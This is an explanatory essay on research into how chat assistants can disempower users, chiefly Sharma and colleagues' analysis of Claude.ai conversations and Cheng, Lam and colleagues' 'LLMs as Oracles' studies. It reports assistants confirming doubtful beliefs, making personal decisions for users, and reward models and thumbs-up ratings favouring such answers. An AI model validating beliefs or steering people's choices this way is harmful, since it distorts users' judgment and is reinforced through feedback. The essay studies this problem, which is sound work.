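Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025 for evidence of what happens to people who bring their conflicts to an assistant, which written intentions don't show. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They define values as lasting principles that each person has to discover for herself, not passing preferences.

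A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Warning signs included a person leaving moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude, and Claude confirming doubtful beliefs. A version of Claude rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on such a short scale.

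Severe cases were rare. Anthropic calls a case severe when the AI's influence is so extensive that the person's independent judgment is "fundamentally compromised". About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts the figure for actions at 1 in 6,000. But moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development. People probably bring their hardest conflicts to conversations about relationships and health.

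The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since people who regret something may never come back to say so. After sending messages that Claude had drafted, some users wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments.

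Regret is hard to interpret when someone is divided. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to leave her partner, asks Claude to write a breakup message, and sends it. She may regret this because Claude pushed her into something she didn't want. But if she wanted both to leave and to stay, she might have regretted staying just as much. Either choice would have been misaligned with one of her values, so we can't use the definition to determine whether Claude disempowered her. A better guide would be whether Claude presented both sides of her conflict before writing the message, and whether she had a chance to change her mind.

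In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. Someone torn between two options may be greatly relieved to have the decision made for her, and her thumbs-up would reflect that relief whether or not the decision suited her. She also gives the rating after the answer has influenced her, which is the same weakness that Carroll and colleagues identify in final reward.

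Ratings can become training data. The researchers tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for disempowerment. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain. The mix of people leaving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

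### Chatbots as oracles

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied the requests themselves in *LLMs as Oracles*. They say that someone uses a language model as an oracle when she asks it for an interpretation, judgment, decision or script on a personal matter, instead of asking for help in producing her own. They took about 68,000 prompts from two public collections of conversations, WildChat and ThoughtTrace. The table shows in what share of the relevant prompts people used the model as an oracle.

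| Task | Using the model as an oracle | Asking for help instead | Oracle share, WildChat | Oracle share, ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Why do I keep procrastinating? | What are common reasons for procrastinating? | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? | Over 90% | Over 90% |
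| Choosing what to do | What should my fitness goals be? | How could I work out my fitness goals? | 44% | 45% |
| Writing to someone | Write the message for me | Make my draft warmer | 56% | 52% |

They also analysed about 141,000 messages that 52 people had donated from their own ChatGPT or Claude histories, covering December 2022 to August 2026. The oracle share rose steadily over this period (correlation with time 0.80). People increasingly asked the model to make a decision and less often asked it to lay out the options. Only 12 of the 52 people correctly identified the role they used AI for most often. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought the amount was about right.

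One participant reported tending to let AI decide when stressed or facing big decisions, but preferring to work things out alone when life was calmer. These preferences conflict, and an assistant that learned only from the stressful periods would conclude that this person likes being told what to do.

But the requests alone don't show who is divided. "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" and a question about whether to quit a job both count as oracle use. Someone who doesn't care how she spends the evening loses very little by letting a chatbot choose. Someone asking about her job may be torn, or she may have already decided and want reassurance. To tell these people apart, researchers would have to ask them what they want, both before the conversation and some time afterwards.

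An experiment with 520 people comes closer, because everyone in it had a real decision they were unsure about. Some discussed it with an AI, while others discussed it with an AI posing as another participant. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages when people knew they were talking to an AI and 11% when they thought they were talking to a person. Cheng and colleagues caution that the two AIs may have differed in conversational style, so beliefs about AI may not explain the whole gap.

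Disagreeing with people doesn't seem to discourage oracle use. In a three-week study of 1,015 people, oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that always affirmed the user, 5.5% of messages to one that challenged them, and 4.4% of messages to a balanced one. The difference is only about one percentage point, but it suggests an assistant shouldn't simply argue against whichever side a divided person is leaning towards. People increasingly used the challenging chatbot as a judge of right and wrong.

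Older oracles, such as a coin toss, may have been better for someone in two minds, because they left more of the thinking to the person. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reactions to a coin toss reflect what they already wanted. If a coin picks flight A and Alice is disappointed, she has learned something about her own preference. A chatbot that recommends A also gives her confident reasons for it, and may have picked A because her question hinted that she was leaning that way. This makes her less likely to notice any disappointment.

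Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of making models less oracular. Telling the model that the user wanted to figure the matter out for themselves consistently worked. When the models had to guess the user's goal, the three commercial ones assumed that people wanted a fast answer 49% to 58% of the time, while smaller open models did so at most 8% of the time. The second way was to train open models on pairs of answers, with the less oracular answer marked as better. This worked about as well as prompting, but the models that changed most scored lower on an automated measure of quality.

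The researchers then showed 200 people the original answers and less oracular versions. People chose the original answers when asked which they preferred, but the less oracular ones when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A reward model trained only on responses to the first question would learn to favor verdicts, because its training data would not include the other preference.
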